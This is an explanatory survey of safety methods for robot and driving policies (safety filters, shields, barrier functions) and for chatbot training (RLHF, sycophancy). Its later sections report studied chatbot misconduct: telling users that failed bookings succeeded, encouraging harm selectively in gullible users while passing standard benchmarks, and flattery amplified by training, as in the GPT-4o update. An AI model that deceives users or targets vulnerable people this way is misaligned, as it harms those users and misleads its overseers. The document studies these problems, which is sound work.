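The *simulation gap* is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the world. It can come from the physics, the images or the simulated people. *RECAST* (2026) found that the same driving policy got different results depending on how the simulator drew the other vehicles, so the drawing may be what causes a crash. To keep its student networks from relying on such quirks, *OPTED* left their image-processing parts unchanged during training.

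The software between the policy and the wheels can matter as much. VaVAM was trained mostly on slow driving, and at motorway speeds it commanded sudden braking, which the simulator's steering and braking software turned into swerves. *OPTED* changed that software to keep within the limits of tyre grip, and the retrained model's score rose from 37.1 to 50.6 with no change to the policy.

The usual remedy is to vary the simulation. For each run, the software randomly picks settings ξ, such as friction, the robot's weight, sensor delay or lighting, from a range that the designer chooses. Training then looks for

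max over π of E_ξ[ J_ξ(π) ]

where J_ξ(π) is the expected reward under those settings. A policy that works across the whole range is less likely to depend on one simulator's peculiarities.

Training across varied simulated conditions has limits. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and 67 metres if it brakes at 3. Suppose each simulated world has a braking rate drawn uniformly between 3 and 8, and the policy can't tell how slippery the road is. If it always leaves 50 metres, it will stop in time in 80% of the worlds and crash in the other 20%. Because training optimises the average result across worlds, it may produce this policy if the crash penalty is too small. With a large enough penalty, the car will leave 67 metres even on dry roads. Neither policy would be safe on ice that allows only 1 metre per second squared,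 where the car would need 200 metres, because the training range didn't include such ice.

Tayal and Nambi tested their robots under colours and lighting that were absent from training. When both changed, SafeVLA's violation cost for finding an object rose from 1.82 to 3.27, while their own method's fell from 1.44 to 0.77, apparently because it became more cautious. But in another navigation task, their method's violation cost rose from 6.9 to 10.7, so designers can't count on it being cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

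Some researchers replace the hand-built simulator with a learned one. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot policy under a cost limit inside a model that predicts video of each action's results. This avoids risky practice on hardware, but errors in the predicted video become part of the simulation gap. The best evidence that a policy works despite this gap is a trial on the real machine. *VLA-Stem* (2026) adds a small obstacle-avoiding policy to an existing robot model. The combined system succeeded without a collision in 52.8% of simulated attempts, compared with 23.7% for the strongest alternative, and it also had fewer collisions with both still and moving obstacles in real-world tests.

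### Why training normally stops before release

Developers normally freeze a policy before release, so that it makes decisions but no longer changes, even though live service has no simulation gap and supplies more experience than any laboratory. The first reason is exploration. If each of 3,000 cars made ten decisions a second and tried something random once in every 10,000 decisions, the fleet would run three experiments a second. Most would be harmless, but the people affected would not have agreed to them.

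Freezing a system also keeps its safety evidence relevant, because test results apply only to the version tested. Engineers can reproduce faults in a frozen version, and they can restore an earlier version if a new one turns out worse, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

A frozen policy can still contribute to learning, as in Waymo's outer loop. *π*0.6* similarly collects a batch of attempts before retraining the robot's policy. Each round starts from the original general model rather than the previous round's version, to help prevent drift.

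The disadvantage is that when the outer loop reveals a fault, every car keeps driving with it until a corrected version has passed its tests, unless the company takes the cars off the road or restricts where they can drive. Some delay is worth accepting, because a hurried correction could introduce a different fault in every car at once.

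## Checking each action before it is carried out

A frozen policy still contains faults that nobody has found. Engineers can stop some of them from causing harm by putting a *safety filter* between the policy and the motors. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a filter as a monitor that evaluates each command and an intervention mechanism that replaces unsafe ones. A command is unsafe if it would break a limit now or make a violation unavoidable later. The filter doesn't require information about how the policy chose the command, so engineers can use it with a network that nobody understands.

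The hard part is finding a replacement for a rejected action. A moving car can't simply refuse to act, because holding its present speed is also an action. A filter therefore needs a *fallback*, such as full braking, and has to reject any action after which the fallback would no longer work. Suppose a delivery robot travelling at 2 metres per second can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop. If the filter runs ten times a second, the robot covers 0.2 metres between checks. At 2.1 metres from a wall it could still stop in time, but the filter has to start braking there, because another step at full speed would take the robot to 1.9 metres, too close to stop.

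### Shields from a logical rule

A *shield* is a filter that software derives from a formal rule and a model of the environment. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things unfold over time, such as "once a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". They build the shield in four steps:

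1. Software turns the rule into a small state machine that keeps track of whether the rule still holds.
2. The designers add a coarse model of the surroundings with a limited number of states. It has to include everything the real surroundings could do, and it may include things they could not.
3. Software treats the result as a game in which the surroundings play against the machine. It marks the states that break the rule, then any state from which the surroundings can force the machine into a marked one, and repeats until it finds no more.
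4. In the remaining states, the shield allows only actions that keep the machine out of the marked ones, whatever the surroundings do.

Step 3 lets the shield act early. For example, a robot might be moving along a corridor of cells towards a staircase. It can travel zero, one or two cells per step, and can change its speed by one each step. If it is three cells from the stairs at speed two and keeps going at that speed, it will end up one cell away, still on the floor. But it can then slow only to speed one, which takes it over the edge. The shield therefore makes it slow down while it is still three cells away.

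A shield can sit before the policy and give it a list of allowed actions, or sit after it and replace any disallowed action. Either way, it enforces the rule during both training and service, however slowly the policy learns. The proof holds only if the model from step 2 includes all behaviour that could affect the rule, so it doesn't cover a car that brakes harder than the model allows. The model can leave out everything else, such as the colour of the carpet in the staircase example.

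### Barrier functions, and a robot approaching a person

Corridor cells are a crude way to describe a machine that moves smoothly. A *control barrier function* is a function h of the state that is non-negative in safe states. The filter limits how fast h can fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The gain α is a positive number that the designers choose. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so the machine can get close to the edge of the safe set but can't cross it. At each moment the filter looks for the action u that is closest to the policy's proposal and still satisfies the inequality:

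minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

The definition in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) adds the condition that h counts as a control barrier function only if, in every state, some permitted action satisfies the inequality. With that condition, the filter keeps any system that starts in the safe set inside it, a property called forward invariance. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) defines safety as this property. Proving forward invariance requires equations for how the machine's state changes in response to each command.

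Suppose a robot is 1.5 metres from a person, the minimum distance is 0.5 metres and the gain is 1 per second. Let h be the distance minus 0.5, which makes it 1 metre here. If the robot advances at speed v while the person approaches at speed w, h falls at v + w, so the inequality becomes

v ≤ α(distance − 0.5) − w

When the person approaches at 0.3 metres per second, the robot may advance at no more than 0.7 metres per second. The filter leaves a proposed speed of 0.5 unchanged and cuts a proposed speed of 1 to 0.7. The limit falls as the two get closer. At 0.8 metres the robot has to stand still, and any closer it has to back away.

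If the person walks at 1.6 metres per second instead, the cap at 1.5 metres is −0.6, so the robot must reverse at 0.6 metres per second or faster. If a wall or a pushchair blocks its way, the guarantee fails and the person closes the 1-metre margin in about 0.6 seconds. Even on an open floor, a robot that can reverse at only 1 metre per second can't satisfy the inequality once the distance falls below 1.1 metres. The person then closes the remaining 0.6 metres of margin in one second. No choice of gain can fix this, because somebody who walks faster than the robot can reverse will eventually reach it. The designers would need a different kind of limit, such as one on the force of contact.

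The gain affects the robot's speed even when it has plenty of room. With a gain of 2, the first cap would be 1.7 metres per second instead of 0.7, so the robot would approach quickly and slow down late. That is safe only if it can brake hard enough, but the simple formula assumes that it can change speed instantly. For machines with significant momentum, engineers use higher-order barrier functions, which account for acceleration.

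### Reachability analysis

*Reachability analysis* computes the full set of states from which the machine can still stay safe. In its best-known form, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the software calculates a value for each state:

V(x) = max over the machine's responses, min over disturbances, of the smallest safety margin at any later time

V is the margin the machine will have left if it responds as well as possible while everything outside its control goes as badly as possible. Suppose a delivery robot is moving at 2 metres per second towards a wall 3 metres away, on a floor where its brakes could slow it by anywhere from 1 to 1.5 metres per second squared. In the worst case it stops after 2 metres, so V is 1 metre. If the wall were 2 metres away, V would be zero and the robot would have to brake immediately. At 1.5 metres, V would be negative, so the robot couldn't rule out a collision.

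A filter can accept every proposed action while V is positive and switch to the best safe response when V reaches zero. Like a barrier function, this keeps the machine in the safe set. Because this set is as large as possible, the filter never intervenes earlier than necessary. The drawback is that it responds abruptly at the last moment, whereas a barrier function would slow the machine gradually.

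The analysis needs a model of the motion, bounds on the disturbances and a lot of computation. If the software divides each quantity into 100 values, a robot described by its position and speed has 10,000 states to check. Schester's merging car, described by six numbers, would have a trillion. *Safety with Agency* (2025) notes that any filter can be hard to build when a system has many dimensions. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which also sketches a filter for an assistant's replies, describes using neural networks to approximate the value instead of computing it state by state. Neural networks can handle far larger problems, but they may be wrong in untested states, so the proof doesn't cover a network unless somebody verifies it separately.

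### Collisions with and without a filter

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods in the CARLA driving simulator, where the car can speed up, hold its speed, slow down or change lane. One method is a simple filter that checks the policy's actions in order of preference and carries out the first that would keep a safe distance from up to four neighbouring cars.

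Yan and colleagues' own system has eleven networks, each trained on a different set of actions. If the distance check rejects the first network's choice, a network trained without that action selects a different one. The table gives the percentage of test runs without a collision. In the last three rows, nearby cars sometimes force their way into the learning car's lane.

| Setting | Plain RL | RL with a multiplier | RL with the simple filter | Yan and colleagues' system |
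|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 8.6% | 96.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Merging | 97.3% | 57.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Leaving by an exit | 62.1% | 40.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Two lanes, forced lane changes | 5.0% | 37.9% | 38.0% | 92.9% |
| Merging, forced lane changes | 62.0% | 48.7% | 89.7% | 95.4% |
| Exit, forced lane changes | 27.5% | 64.2% | 66.6% | 92.7% |

In ordinary traffic, the filters prevented nearly every collision. Plain RL completed the merge in only 59.3% of runs. The filters also helped during training, when plain RL crashed in more than 95% of runs in every setting and the full system never crashed.

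Forced lane changes were much harder, and on two lanes the simple filter avoided a collision in only 38% of runs. Part of the full system's advantage came from its mapping rules, one of which treats a car straddling the line as occupying both lanes. Without those rules, the full system's collision-avoidance rate fell from 92.9% to 37.7%. How well the same distance formula protects a car can therefore depend on which neighbouring cars the software applies it to.

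The highway tests ran below normal highway speeds. The learning car could not exceed 10 metres per second (22 mph), and the other cars started at 5 or 6 metres per second. Every position came directly from the simulator, so the tests did not show how the filter performs when a car is missed or misplaced.

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, tested shields against a deliberately reckless version of CARLA's standard driver. In one scenario, two cars approach a junction with no signals, and in another, pedestrians use a crosswalk. For the junction, the model divides distance into steps of 2 metres and speed into steps of 1 metre per second, which gives about 1.1 million combinations for two cars. It overestimates acceleration and underestimates braking to make the shield more cautious. The shields prevented every collision in both scenarios, across a range of starting positions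 and speeds. However, the car occasionally entered a state in which the shield had no safe action available, because the model's steps were too coarse. No collision followed, but the proof did not cover those moments.

A shield designed for the worst possible behavior from everyone nearby can make a car very cautious. For a simulated parking lot, Cano Córdoba therefore used a *probabilistic shield*, which intervenes only when an action makes a collision too likely. The car drove among pedestrians in 20 different arrangements for 20 seconds each. An automatic emergency brake was active 19% of the time when used alone and 8% of the time when combined with the shield. The shield alone gave the smoothest ride.

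The published figures show gentler driving but don't include collisions. The shield judges each action relative to the best one available. If the required ratio is 0.9 and the best action has a 50% chance of avoiding a collision, the shield will allow an action with a 45% chance. A threshold of 0.9 therefore doesn't guarantee that the car will be safe 90% of the time.

In *LA-RL*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a barrier-function planner on a simulated three-lane highway. A small language model chooses when to change lane, and the planner works out the steering and acceleration. The car completed 100, 98 and 84 of 100 one-minute runs in light, medium and dense traffic, respectively. The best unfiltered RL policy in each condition completed 94, 24 and 7. The systems differed in more than the filter, so the filter doesn't account for the whole gap. The paper's title refers to "safety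 guarantees", but the car failed in 16 of the dense-traffic runs.

### How filters fail

A filter relies on estimated distances, which can be wrong. If the robot in the barrier example overestimates distance by 0.2 metres, it will let a person come within 0.3 metres while its software reads 0.5. Designers can add a margin when they know how large the error can be, but a margin doesn't help if the sensors miss a person altogether. Old readings can also make the robot overestimate distance. If the reading of 1.5 metres is half a second old and the person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the true distance is 0.7 metres even if the robot hasn't moved.

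Cano Córdoba's shields handle delay by considering every state the world could have reached since the last reading and allowing only actions that are safe in all of them. This caution reduces performance. In a grid-world test, a robot collected treasures while avoiding a child who was chasing it. With a shield that gave the robot a list of safe actions, the average number of treasures it collected fell from 50 to 30 as the delay rose from zero to three steps.

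Sometimes every available action breaks a limit. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study how this happens when staying within a safety limit requires more than the motors or brakes can deliver. It can also happen when two limits conflict. Cano Córdoba's parking software runs a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian, so in principle one shield could require the car to accelerate while another required it to brake, though this never happened in the tests.

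One remedy is *slack*, which lets the filter break the limit by a small amount at a heavy penalty. Shu and colleagues attribute the poor results of two earlier planners partly to their having no slack. The planners often found no solution or failed to slow down in time, and completed only 32 and 29 of 100 runs even in light traffic. But the original proof no longer applies to a filter that can break the limit. Another remedy is to choose a default action in advance. When the gaps ahead, behind and alongside are all too short, the lookup table that Yan and colleagues use lists holding speed as the safe action. Holding speed may be the least bad choice, but it can still end in a collision.

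*Constant interventions.* Suppose a person is standing between a robot and the cup it has to fetch. The policy keeps proposing to move forward, the filter keeps reducing the speed to zero, and the robot stands there until the person moves. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these unwanted resting points, as well as filtered systems that circle forever or wander off without limit. All of these can satisfy the barrier condition. Stopping is a nuisance in a kitchen, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a hazard that the barrier function doesn't measure. Filters can also switch on and off repeatedly, as Cano Córdoba's did at the junction when delays were long. It braked for the worst the other car might do, then released the brakes when that didn't happen.

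A policy trained with the filter always on can come to depend on it. Suppose training rewards speed. A policy that proposes full acceleration in every state drives much like a careful one, because the filter does the braking, so training does not teach it to brake. No real filter is perfect, though. If a filter misses one unsafe proposal in 1,000, and a careful policy makes one such proposal a day, an unsafe action will get through about every three years. If the policy makes 1,000 unsafe proposals a day, one will get through every day.

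Designers can subtract a little reward each time the filter intervenes, although this penalty is as hard to set as any other. Alternatively, they can have the policy predict the filter's behaviour when it plans, so that the machine chooses routes that don't trigger the filter. *Safety with Agency* calls this filter-aware planning. Either way, they should also test the policy in simulation with the filter off, because a bad driver can have as clean a collision record as a good one if the filter has prevented its crashes so far.

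### Waymo's onboard layer and the case for doing without one

Waymo's *onboard validation layer* is a filter that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo says the layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, and calls this design non-negotiable for cars that drive without a human.

Waymo also says that the layer uses AI techniques such as RL and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Some of its checks could be exact, such as whether a bend requires more grip than the tyres have. But whether a path risks a collision depends on what other people will do, and a learned prediction can be wrong. The layer therefore adds some assurance for the car, but not the kind of guarantee that a shield gives under its assumptions. Like the Critic, it may share blind spots with the driving software. Waymo's account doesn't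 give the number of interventions or misses.

A filter also enforces only the limits it is given. A speed-limit check, for example, would have approved the speed of the Waymo car that hit the child in Santa Monica.

In *end-to-end* driving, a single network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such systems and say they are capable of humanlike reasoning. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that "pure" end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. He said that even the best models hallucinate, and that a car can't redo a bad output.

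One argument against a separate check is that it may have less information than the driving network. The network can use anything in the camera image, such as another driver waving the car through. A check that works from a list of objects and speeds may miss the wave and could reject a sensible move. Hand-written rules also cope poorly with complicated traffic. Waymo has accepted part of this argument. It replaced many specialised modules with a few large models, partly because hand-written assumptions were brittle.

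False alarms are the other main objection. If real dangers are rare enough, most alarms will be false, as with the classifier that screens a chatbot's replies. The share of needless interventions therefore grows as the policy improves. An unnecessary emergency stop can also cause a rear-end crash. The check is still worth having if most needless interventions are mild and the necessary ones save lives.

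However, engineers can also put a filter on the path that comes out of an end-to-end network, so a company may call its system end-to-end whether or not it has a filter. The useful comparison would be between crash rates on real roads for the same policy with and without a check. Waymo says it tried a purely end-to-end approach and found it inadequate, but its post gives no such figures. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo favours also suit a company with a long head start. The simulated studies support having a check, but their unfiltered policies often drove terribly and some of their filters had perfect information, so the benefit to a good driver on a real street could be much smaller. Still, a driverless car needs some protection from its network's rare mistakes, and critics of separate checks need to show what else would provide it.

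In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) argue that runtime filters block dangerous actions without checking whether the original policy can drive safely from the situation that follows. Their method keeps the original network fixed and trains a small addition to it. It also learns to estimate whether the original policy would stay safe from the current state, and whether the car could get back to a state where it would. The addition adjusts the car's path only when the safety estimate is low and recovery looks possible. It hands control back only when the safety estimate is high again, which reduces switching back and forth.

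In one test scenario based on a recorded drive, a car entered from the side as the self-driving car approached a red light. The original policy braked harder and still collided. The edited policy sped up from 7.3 to 8.2 metres per second and got past the other car. A filter whose only fallback was braking might have made things worse.

Across 1,708 simulated scenarios, the original policy crashed or left the drivable area in 244. Editing its actions prevented 117 of these failures but caused 13 new ones, leaving 140. Retraining the whole network with RL prevented 111 but caused failures in 593 scenarios that had been safe. In the originally safe scenarios, edits took up only 1.19% of the driving time.

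Guan and Li prove that their method keeps the car safe after any disturbance from which it can recover. But the proof assumes exact knowledge of which states are recoverable, while the software estimates this with neural networks. Their large test compares editing with retraining, not with a separate runtime filter, so it doesn't show whether editing or a filter would have prevented more of the 244 failures.

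## Training dialogue systems without rewarding flattery or harm

A chatbot has no equivalent of a car's stopping distance to check, so its safety depends heavily on what its training rewards. Much of that reward comes from people's opinions of its replies.

### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

RL from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a model that already writes fluent answers. Developers have trained it to continue a vast amount of text and then to imitate good example answers. RLHF adds three steps:

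1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person chooses the better one.
2. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to score answers so that the scores predict those choices. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. A lead of one point means that people prefer A about 73% of the time.
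3. RL adjusts the chatbot towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The third step looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of E[ r(x, y) ] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and π_base is the starting model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which constrained policy optimisation also uses to measure how much a policy has changed. β sets how strongly training pushes for reward. Without the KL penalty, the chatbot could drift towards odd answers that score well only because they are unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

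Companies usually add other rewards. OpenAI says it rewards answers that are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published rules and liked by users. The weights on these rewards shape the chatbot's behaviour, so choosing them is a safety decision.

### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Raters who give a single overall preference between two answers have to weigh helpfulness against harm. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer follows the request better, but a refusal is safer. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two judgements. Their crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Workers agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall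 preference.

The team, at Peking University, trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* on the harm rankings and safety labels. The cost model gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. Training then solves

maximise E[ R(x, y) ] subject to E[ C(x, y) ] + d ≤ 0

where R is the reward, C is the cost and d adjusts how strict the limit is. The Lagrangian method raises or lowers the price of harm as training goes on.

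Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to stay under the limit, but RL could not easily ensure that, so they limited the average cost instead. Harmless answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. If the limit d is zero, for example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 meet it, because their average is −0.1.

They applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. From the second round on, they also attacked the model to find prompts that still drew harmful answers. On their test prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's helpfulness rating rose by 364 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original. They also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. The extreme ones sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness,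 and the moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable penalty.

The starting model had little safety training, so large gains were easier to achieve than they would be with a current product. The cost model was also imperfect. A version trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified about 86% of answers as safe or unsafe, and correctly identified the more harmful of two answers about 70% of the time. The method handled only single exchanges, so it did not address harm that builds up over a long conversation.

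Later work kept the separate scores and changed the limit or the training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that take images, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the adjustable penalty with a fixed one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes successors including *RAD*, which constrains the whole distribution of costs rather than only their average, and *SafeDPO*, which replaces the RL stage with supervised learning. That paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates an answer.

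### How approval becomes flattery

Sycophancy can come from a small bias in the ratings. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed the objective in the third step of RLHF, which has an exact solution if training works perfectly:

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y))

Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

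Training can turn a mild preference for agreement among raters into a strong habit in the chatbot. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the chatbot can either agree or correct it. The starting model agrees 20% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. The agreeing answer scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more than the correction, so training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5 to the power β, where a larger β means stronger optimization for the raters' preferences. The chatbot agrees 27% of the time if β is 1, 65% if β is 5 and 94% if β is 10.

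If raters favour the correction, the same pressure makes the chatbot more truthful. Training also has little to amplify if the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief. In the example, a model that agreed 0.1% of the time before training would still agree less than 1% of the time with β at 5.

To test how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers increased, the chosen answer agreed with the mistake more often on those prompts and less often on the rest.

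They also derived a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the answer endorses a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 would return the chatbot to agreeing 20% of the time. The corrected policy is provably the closest to the ordinary RLHF result among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model. They have not yet tested the correction in training. It needs a detector for agreement with false beliefs, and the chatbot could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

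*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study, examined how often people preferred the more agreeable answer in three datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. The more agreeable answer won 59% of the pairs that differed, close to the figure in the example. However, many users had made valid claims that deserved agreement.

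The results differed between groups of raters. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on answers. It trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators from five countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple claim that people generally prefer flattery. Even so, the formula shows that a small bias can matter if optimization is strong enough.

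Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee's team had a language model write grading instructions for 20 desirable qualities, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some rewarded agreement outright, and the one for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training on instructions that emphasised these qualities, a small model wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% after training on instructions that favoured the opposite qualities. The team had picked qualities likely to cause trouble, and 20 random ones had effects in both directions, so the study shows how such a bias can arise but not how common it is.

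### When users do the rating

Paid raters usually judge conversations that other people had, whereas a thumbs-up comes from the user, whom the chatbot may have just flattered. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, partly because people favour answers that match their own mistakes.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested an extreme version of this. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The users talked about personal problems, asked for help with bookings or advice about risky behaviour, or raised political questions. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to make highly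 rated replies more likely, then used the updated model for the next round.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot encouraged drug use, violence and theft when users wanted encouragement. When its booking tool failed, it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because they could not see the error and rated the false confirmation more highly.

The researchers then changed the therapy-style conversations so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Background notes implied that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving appropriate advice to everyone else. The effect persisted when the notes no longer described the users as gullible. Treating the two groups differently earns the most reward, so a chatbot that can personalise its replies can also learn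 to target vulnerable people.

Standard tests did not detect this. The chatbot trained with 2% gullible users scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Reading samples would not be much more reliable. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would see two with gullible users on average, and would have a 13% chance of seeing none.

Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the benchmark scores. In another test, a second AI model removed harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it began discouraging people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The second model had more trouble recognising this as harmful.

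No real people took part in these experiments, and the researchers call the feedback in the risky-advice setting unrealistic. The results therefore show how training on such ratings affects a model, but not how many users would give them. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same problems.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and trained it on fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

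Suppose the main reward favours an honest correction by 1 point and user ratings favour a flattering answer by 2. If user ratings have a weight of 20% and the main reward has the other 80%, the correction scores higher by 0.8 − 0.4, or 0.4 points. If user ratings have a weight of 40%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2 points. The combined reward favours flattery when user ratings have a weight above one-third.

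As a stopgap before the rollback, the company changed the instructions the model receives at the start of each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. The company at first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not allowing for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

This explanation fits both the formal analysis and the experiment with simulated users. But OpenAI called it an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed one change at a time, so how much each change contributed is unknown.

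The safety tests that could block a release had mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, but this time the model put ordinary users at risk. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some versions early, and treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to delay a release, even when it could not measure them precisely. It also planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help discourage advice people later regret, but someone who has grown dependent on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for months.

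Memory can make a model more agreeable without any further training. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models by putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The users were synthetic, so these figures measure sensitivity to a profile, not how often people receive bad advice.

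### Two objections to the war on flattery

Much of this research measures agreement, and a review by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found no study that explicitly measured how people perceive sycophancy. In one common test, researchers ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer and count how often the model changes it. The model could just as easily change its answer because it is generally unreliable as because it is trying to please. Batzner and colleagues recommend calling such results "agreeableness bias" unless people have judged the replies.

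The criticism is fair, but it matters more for terminology than for safety. Falsely telling a traveller that her booking succeeded harms her whether or not she finds it flattering. Users' perceptions can also be a poor guide to whether a system flatters them, since flattery works best on people who don't notice it.

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. Some people tested the chatbot for sycophancy by proposing a bad business idea or pretending to be someone else. Others, including people living with trauma or isolation, sought affirming replies for emotional support. Noshin and colleagues argue that removing such replies entirely may be misguided. But some users compared their need for the chatbot's approval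 to an addiction, so a reply that comforts someone at the time is not necessarily good for them. People who post on Reddit about sycophancy are unlikely to represent all users.

The other objection is that a chatbot trained to resist users may ignore them even when they are right. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, gave four open models two kinds of follow-up message. One pushed a wrong answer without evidence, and the other supplied a reference note supporting the right answer. A good model would be swayed only by the note.

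Before any extra training, Llama-3.1-8B gave up a correct answer under pressure 70.5% of the time on average, and Qwen3-8B did so 17.1% of the time. Ma and colleagues then trained the models to hold firm. On a fact-checking test, this cut Llama's rate of giving in by 32.9 percentage points, but its rate of correcting itself when shown a note also fell, by 53.7 points. A model trained this way might not reconsider when a patient tells it that it has the wrong dose for her medicine.

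The two goals do not always conflict. When Ma and colleagues trained models on both together, both improved on three of the four datasets for Llama, but on only one for Qwen. They also found that many of the same internal components drove both behaviours, which may explain why suppressing one often weakens the other. Developers should therefore test whether a chatbot still accepts good corrections before counting a drop in agreement as progress.

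### Checking the conversation as it happens

Training does not prevent every harmful reply, so companies also check replies while the system is in use. Most checks are classifiers that score one message at a time, and they have the problems with false alarms and missing context described earlier. Some newer filters keep a running total of risk across a conversation. According to *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026), these filters mostly screen for users trying to trick a model into misbehaving. They can miss a user who is gradually replacing friends with a chatbot, because that user may never send a suspicious message.

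Picano and Niyato divide the relationship into five stages, from using the chatbot as a tool to giving up human relationships for it. They count only the last stage as harmful. The software cannot observe the stage directly, so at each turn it does the following:

1. It looks for four cues in the user's message, such as treating the chatbot as a being with feelings.
2. It updates the estimated probability of each stage.
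3. It considers five ways to reply, from encouraging companionship to directing the user towards other people. It allows one only if some plan starting with it keeps the risk of reaching the harmful stage over the next eight turns below a set tolerance. The plan has to pass under three different models of how the user might react.
4. A trained network chooses among the allowed options, favouring the one that leaves open the most safe and useful continuations. A language model then writes the reply.

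The third step works like a shield because it rules out any action that leaves no safe continuation. Picano and Niyato compared the method with simpler ones in 600 simulated conversations of 30 turns each. In the results below, the method planned two turns ahead with a tolerance of 5%.

| Method | Conversations that reached the harmful stage | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
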